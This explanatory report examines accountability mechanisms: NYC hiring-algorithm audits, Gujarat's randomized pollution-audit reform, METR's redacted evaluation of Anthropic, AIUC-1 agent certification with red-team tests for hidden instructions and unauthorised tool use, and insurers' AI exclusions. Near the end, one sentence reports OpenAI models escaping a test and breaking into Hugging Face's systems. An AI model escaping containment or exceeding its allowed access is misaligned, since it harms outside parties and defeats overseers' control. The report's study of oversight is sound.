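Auditors also have a good deal of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the rules leave open how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. The audit may also exclude past data, such as data from a particular period, if the summary discloses this. An auditor who hopes for repeat business could make several defensible choices that each raise the ratio slightly, without writing anything false.

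### Employers who publish nothing

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how much of this reaches the public. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers much as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every 20 employers, and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool, about one for every 30.

The study can't show whether the 95% of employers for which it found no audit were breaking the law. Some of the 391 may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover how they use them. Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several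 is therefore exempt. The employer makes this judgement itself and doesn't have to publish it. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or is exempt from it.

This discretion also affects which results the public sees. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring tools do score that high, or vendors fix the ones that don't before the results are published. But employers with poor results also have the most reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them, since a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant who sues.

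Suppose 100 employers each use a hiring tool, and 60 of the tools have ratios above 0.8 while 40 have lower ones. If a quarter of the employers in the first group and one in 20 in the second publish an audit, the public sees 15 audits with ratios above 0.8 and two with lower ones. Even if every auditor is honest, about 88% of the published audits show a ratio above 0.8, although only 60% of the tools have one.

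An employer may decide not to publish an audit without meaning to conceal bias. A careful company might hire an auditor, get a ratio of 0.75 that could easily be due to chance, and hear from its lawyers that publishing the figure would invite a lawsuit. Under the law the council wrote, companies that comply face more legal risk than companies that decide they are exempt.

### The Comptroller's review

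The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year of violations could cost more than $500,000. Such fines are a weak deterrent only if the department seldom catches violators.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The instances are only potential because the state's auditors could not see into each company's hiring decisions any better than the students could. Still, the large gap suggests that the department hadn't looked very hard.

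DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews. The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints are unlikely to reveal these employers, because applicants who don't know a tool was used can't complain about it.

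Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the audit made 13 recommendations and that the department committed to adopting most of them. In January 2026, DLA Piper, a law firm, advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. In April, RiskTemplate still described stricter enforcement as yet to come. Law firms and compliance companies benefit when employers expect a crackdown, so their forecasts are weak evidence that one has begun. The most useful change would be to require employers that use scoring software but consider themselves exempt to file a short statement explaining why. The department could then check a random sample of those statements.

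### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Nobody has run an experiment on who should pay for hiring audits, but the Indian state of Gujarat has had a very good one on factory audits. Factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory hires its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and air, and reports to the state regulator.

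The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so presumably some auditors had stopped taking all the measurements.

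Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one during 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
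2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid the auditors. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year only, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000.

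Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with what was in the water and air under both systems.

| | Auditors' reports | Re-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Readings within the legal limit, new system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |
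| Dust and soot readings just below the limit, old system | 73% | 19% | 54 points |
| Dust and soot readings just below the limit, new system | 39% | 14% | 25 points |

Under the old system, auditors understated pollution by reporting figures between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, which made a plant look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some remained, as the last row shows.

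Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it.

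The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts and many of them presumably stayed over the limit. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's penalties, which gave only the dirtiest plants much reason to fear an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time when inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, but more than 70% of the time when they found one at more than ten times the limit.

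### Which change deserves the credit

The experiment can't isolate the effect of who pays the auditor, because the researchers changed this together with random assignment of auditors, higher fees and re-checks. There were too few plants to test each change alone. People still often use the experiment as a convenient example of what happens when the audited party stops paying the auditor.

In the study, the accuracy bonus started a year after the rest of the new system. When it started, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time. The bonus can't be the whole explanation, because auditors under the new system were already reporting higher pollution in the first year. There is also tentative evidence that re-checks improve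 accuracy by themselves, since auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked became more accurate even at plants under the old system.

In the study's second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. This gives good reason to doubt that the new system simply attracted better auditors. It is also evidence against the idea that having more money made auditors honest, since the extra income would have made them more honest at all their plants.

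Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would keep winning work despite occasional re-checks. If nobody re-checked, an auditor on a generous fixed fee could keep the money without taking the measurements, or accept a bribe. A low fixed fee wouldn't pay for the measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment didn't test it, so a city that copied only the central payment couldn't assume it would get Gujarat's results.

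### What carries over to software audits

An auditor of hiring software who wants to work for the same vendor next year has a reason to be lenient. Auditors who measure a factory's waste water have much the same conflict of interest.

New York could adapt the Gujarat remedy fairly easily. Employers and vendors would pay a set fee into a pool, the city would assign auditors from an approved list, and a second auditor would repeat one audit in five. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the total cost in Gujarat at about $1,300 per plant, including the equipment that factories bought to reduce pollution, and the benefits at $7,300. Auditors need more time to understand software than a factory's waste pipe, so a city might assign the same auditor for several years. The researchers suggest this for complicated clients, such as companies with large financial accounts.

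Software is harder to re-check in one respect. A second reading from the same pipe is independent of the first, but a second auditor who recalculates an impact ratio from the same spreadsheet will get the same result even if the employer left out half the applicants. To catch such an omission, the second auditor would need to extract the records directly from the employer's recruitment system. Running the tool again on the same applications would also help, but few vendors allow outsiders to do so. Anyone can, however, rerun Spring Health's chatbot test, VERA-MH, because its code is public.

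Auditors in Gujarat could also compare their readings with a legal limit. Honest audits led to cleaner water because the regulator punished the worst plants. New York sets no limit for the impact ratio and no penalty for a low one, so honest audits might make the results on employers' websites more accurate without changing how they hire. Lawsuits and bad publicity could put some pressure on employers to change, but would also give them more reason to avoid being audited.

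The new system in Gujarat made no clear difference to the share of plants that submitted audits. Only about 70% did so each year, although the law threatened the rest with closure. Some of the rest claimed not to be eligible, much as employers in New York can. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were avoiding audits. New York should probably settle which employers the law covers before it changes who pays the auditors, because assigning auditors at random would not affect employers that skip the audit.

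### Outside evaluation without payment

An unpaid evaluator isn't necessarily independent of the company it evaluates. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit funded by donations, concluded that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic decided what METR could see and publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers move faster, which may well be true, but readers can't check it. Anthropic also dropped a planned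 check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR was free to reveal that there were redactions, and it still published unwelcome conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but METR depends on Anthropic for access rather than money. It needs the company's permission to come back, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

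## Liability insurers and the tests they ask of AI systems

A liability insurer may have to pay the victims of an AI system it covers, so it has a financial reason to find out how dangerous the system is. An auditor who passes a biased hiring tool lacks that reason, because the auditor doesn't have to compensate the applicants the tool rejects.

Liability insurance pays for harm that a business does to other people. Suppose an estate agency uses an AI system to answer its telephone, and the system tells a buyer that a house has never flooded, although it floods every few years. If the buyer sues and wins, the agency's insurer pays the damages, up to the limit in the policy. The insurer may therefore want the system tested before setting a price. The agency, or the vendor that built the system, pays for the tests and the cover, and the insurer chooses the tests. The buyer is a *third party*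 to the insurance contract and has no say in it.

### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). It insures both vendors of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) and the vendors' customers. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the price and availability of this cover depend on an audit against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1.

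Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* describes a certification process that takes four to eight weeks. An initial review finds gaps in the agent's safeguards and policies, and the vendor fixes them. AIUC then attacks the working system with thousands of simulations modelled on real failures, and an outside auditor reviews the evidence. The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

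Many of the standard's 51 requirements concern paperwork and safeguards, such as data policies, limits on what the agent can access and a log of what it does. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* also lists tests that outsiders must repeat at least every three months. AIUC filed the response in July 2026 with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

| Test | What the testers look for |
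|---|---|
| Attacks | Hidden instructions and other tricks that make the agent break its rules |
| Harmful answers | Risky advice, bias, deception, offensive or angry replies |
| Answers outside the agent's job | Political discussion or medical advice, for example |
| Invented facts | False statements that the agent presents as true |
| Use of tools | Unauthorised actions, such as a refund the agent has no authority to give |
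| Other serious risks | Dangers on a list drawn up for the particular system |

Two requirements are optional even though they matter a good deal to the person on the phone: flagging high-risk answers for human review, and letting users interrupt the agent and report problems.

ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, announced on 11 February that it was the first company with a live insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed the agents' robustness but doesn't report how many they failed. Even if an agent passed all 417 tests in a category, it could fail up to about 0.7% of similar attempts. The failure rate in ordinary calls should be lower, because the testers were trying to cause failures.

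ElevenLabs' customers can certify the agents they build on its platform. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, did so in four weeks, and its engineers spent less than two hours configuring the tests. Limebear doesn't say whether Immobiliare.it also bought insurance.

#### Who checks the checker

Outside auditors such as BSI, the British standards company, examine the vendor's safeguards. AIUC accredits these auditors, runs the technical tests itself and issues the certificate. (Limebear describes the auditor as making the final decision, but AIUC's filing is probably the better source on AIUC's own procedure.)

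In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser sees several conflicts of interest in the certification. The vendor chooses its auditor, as New York's employers do, and decides which agent to have certified. AIUC writes the standard, tests against it, certifies the result and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. ElevenLabs also helped write the requirements for voice agents, though it probably knows more than most about how such agents fail.

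AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. This is a good answer, and one that Spring Health, which wrote the chatbot test VERA-MH, could not give, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. In ElevenLabs' announcement, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says "leading insurers" offer the cover. If those insurers pay most of the claims, AIUC could earn fees from lenient certificates for some time before the insurers noticed and dropped the company.

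AIUC is fairly candid about the certificate's limits. In its filing, it discloses a commercial interest in outside testing and warns that if everyone relies on a few testers, those testers' mistakes could give everyone the same false confidence. It also recommends a fresh assessment whenever a vendor changes an agent's underlying model, instructions or tools. Otherwise, an agent that changes the day after a quarterly test could run for three months on an outdated result.

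### Insurers that exclude AI

Many larger insurers have moved in the opposite direction. American insurers rely heavily on Verisk's standard policy wording, and in January 2026 Verisk issued forms that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a broad definition that covers any machine-learning system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that insurers don't have to use the forms.

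The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that it is for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of other people's money. The exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A business could therefore lose cover for a claim just because the person suing alleges that AI was involved.

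More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Some insurers may never use the exclusions; AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to. CSIS reproduces a chart that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count exaggerates how far insurers have withdrawn coverage, because many of those policies were never meant to cover the risk in question. Some ordinary policies can still cover injuries caused by defective AI.

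Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, argues that many businesses have lost AI cover without knowing it (Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Both have something to sell, but a business that reads its policy only after an accident could easily find that they were right. Some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover instead (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*).

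An exclusion in a firm's liability policy can hurt victims in two ways. If a court awards a victim $1 million against an uninsured firm with $200,000, the victim gets at most $200,000. The firm also has less reason to prevent the accident than if it could lose the full $1 million, and no insurer is pressing it to run tests.

### Insurers as private regulators

The case for trusting insurers' tests is that a bad test costs them money. An insurer pays claims if it approves a dangerous agent and loses a customer if it rejects a safe one. It also insures many businesses, so it can learn from one customer's accident and require a safeguard from the rest. A business that needs insurance to win contracts will usually comply. Insurers can therefore act as private regulators. CSIS argues that they are already the most important regulator of AI use in the United States, although most of them currently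 regulate by refusing cover.

Munich Re, a German company, has a particularly direct reason to measure AI performance well. It agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the customer, and its policy pays out if the system does worse, without anyone having to sue. But the money presumably goes to the business that bought the policy, so an applicant rejected by a faulty mortgage tool would still have to seek compensation separately.

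This argument assumes that insurers know what they are covering. In a July 2026 report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, AIUC estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in "silent" cover, meaning policies that don't mention AI and weren't priced for it. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, but the reinsurance broker Lockton Re also finds that general liability insurers don't currently model or price AI risks. An insurer that doesn't price AI risks has no reason to ask for a test.

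### Harm that never becomes a claim

Even an insurer that tests carefully pays only for harm that leads to a successful claim. Suppose an AI failure costs its victims $1 million, and one such case in ten leads to a paid claim for the full amount. The insurer's expected cost is then $100,000 per failure, so a $300,000 safeguard that prevents one failure would lose the insurer money even though it is well worth the price for the public. Insurers also pay legal fees on unsuccessful lawsuits, which narrows the gap a little.

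The insurer can save as much by defeating claims as by preventing harm. With 100 of these failures a year, it expects to pay $10 million. It can save $5 million by halving the number of failures or by making claims so difficult that only one victim in 20 gets paid. Health insurers can likewise save money when patients don't appeal denied claims.

The share of cases that lead to a claim also varies, which affects the tests an insurer would choose. In the example below, the insurer can afford a test for only one of two failures.

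| Failure | Harm per case | Cases that lead to a paid claim | Harm in 100 cases | Insurer's cost for 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wrongly denies a refund that the company promised in writing | $5,000 | 60% | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Hiring tool rejects a capable applicant | $50,000 | 1% | $5 million | $50,000 |

The insurer would test for wrongly denied refunds because they cost it six times as much as the hiring tool does. The hiring tool does ten times as much harm as the denied refunds, but applicants seldom learn why they were rejected, so few sue.

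Policy limits weaken the incentive further in the worst cases. Armilla AI (2026), a specialist insurance firm, offers cover of up to $25 million per organisation, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Suppose 100 people each lose $1 million and all win in court. An insurer with a $25 million limit pays $25 million of the $100 million. If better testing had cut the number of victims to 50, the insurer would still have paid $25 million.

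A fault in a widely used model could cause claims under thousands of policies at once, which Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says insurers can't afford. That risk gives them a strong reason to study the models their customers share, but also to stop covering AI.

A model's developer may pay little of the cost when the model causes harm. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for copyright and similar claims. A firm that pays $60,000 a year and faces a $1 million claim over bad advice from its AI agent could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. The firm and its insurer bear the rest, although OpenAI is better placed to fix the model.

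Some victims have no contract with anybody involved. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. According to CSIS, OpenAI has not agreed.

### The record in older fields

Insurers have shaped safety rules before. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became law in much of the United States. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. These examples, which CSIS describes, show that insurers can change what people build and buy, but not how many lives the insurers saved, because engineering and the law were changing too.

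Cyber insurance, which covers hacking and data theft, has a worse record. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University concluded in a 2025 study that cyber insurance had largely failed as a regulator. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably financed more attacks. If a hacked company can either pay a $1 million ransom or spend $3 million rebuilding its systems, its insurer saves $2 million by covering the ransom, and the next attack may well hit another insurer's customer.

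CSIS blames this failure on missing information. Cyber insurers couldn't see inside their customers' defences and never systematically pooled their records of attacks. AIUC-1 helps with the first problem because AIUC attacks the working system instead of relying on a questionnaire. But insurers still have to compete, and if a rival offers similar cover without weeks of testing, many businesses will probably choose the rival.

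### Lawsuits and paid claims

Most figures on AI so far are counts of lawsuits and incidents. Testudo, which sells AI insurance, found that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Wolfe Research estimates that consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits against American businesses in 2025. The Stanford AI Index tracked only 362 AI incidents worldwide that year, so lists of incidents must miss many.

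The sums CSIS mentions range from C$812 for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and include $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake fraud and a $110 million defamation claim against Google. These sums aren't comparable as insurance losses, because Arup was itself the victim, the Google figure is a demand, and Anthropic is paying from its own funds. OpenAI reportedly has cover for such risks up to about $300 million, a fifth of Anthropic's settlement.

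None of these figures can replace the made-up figure of one in ten in the example above. Replacing it would require knowing how many people AI systems harmed, including those who never sued, and how many of them received a payment. Schwarcz and Wolff recommend that regulators require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form. If the reports included harm that nobody claimed for, researchers could check whether agents that did well on AIUC-1 went on to hurt fewer people.
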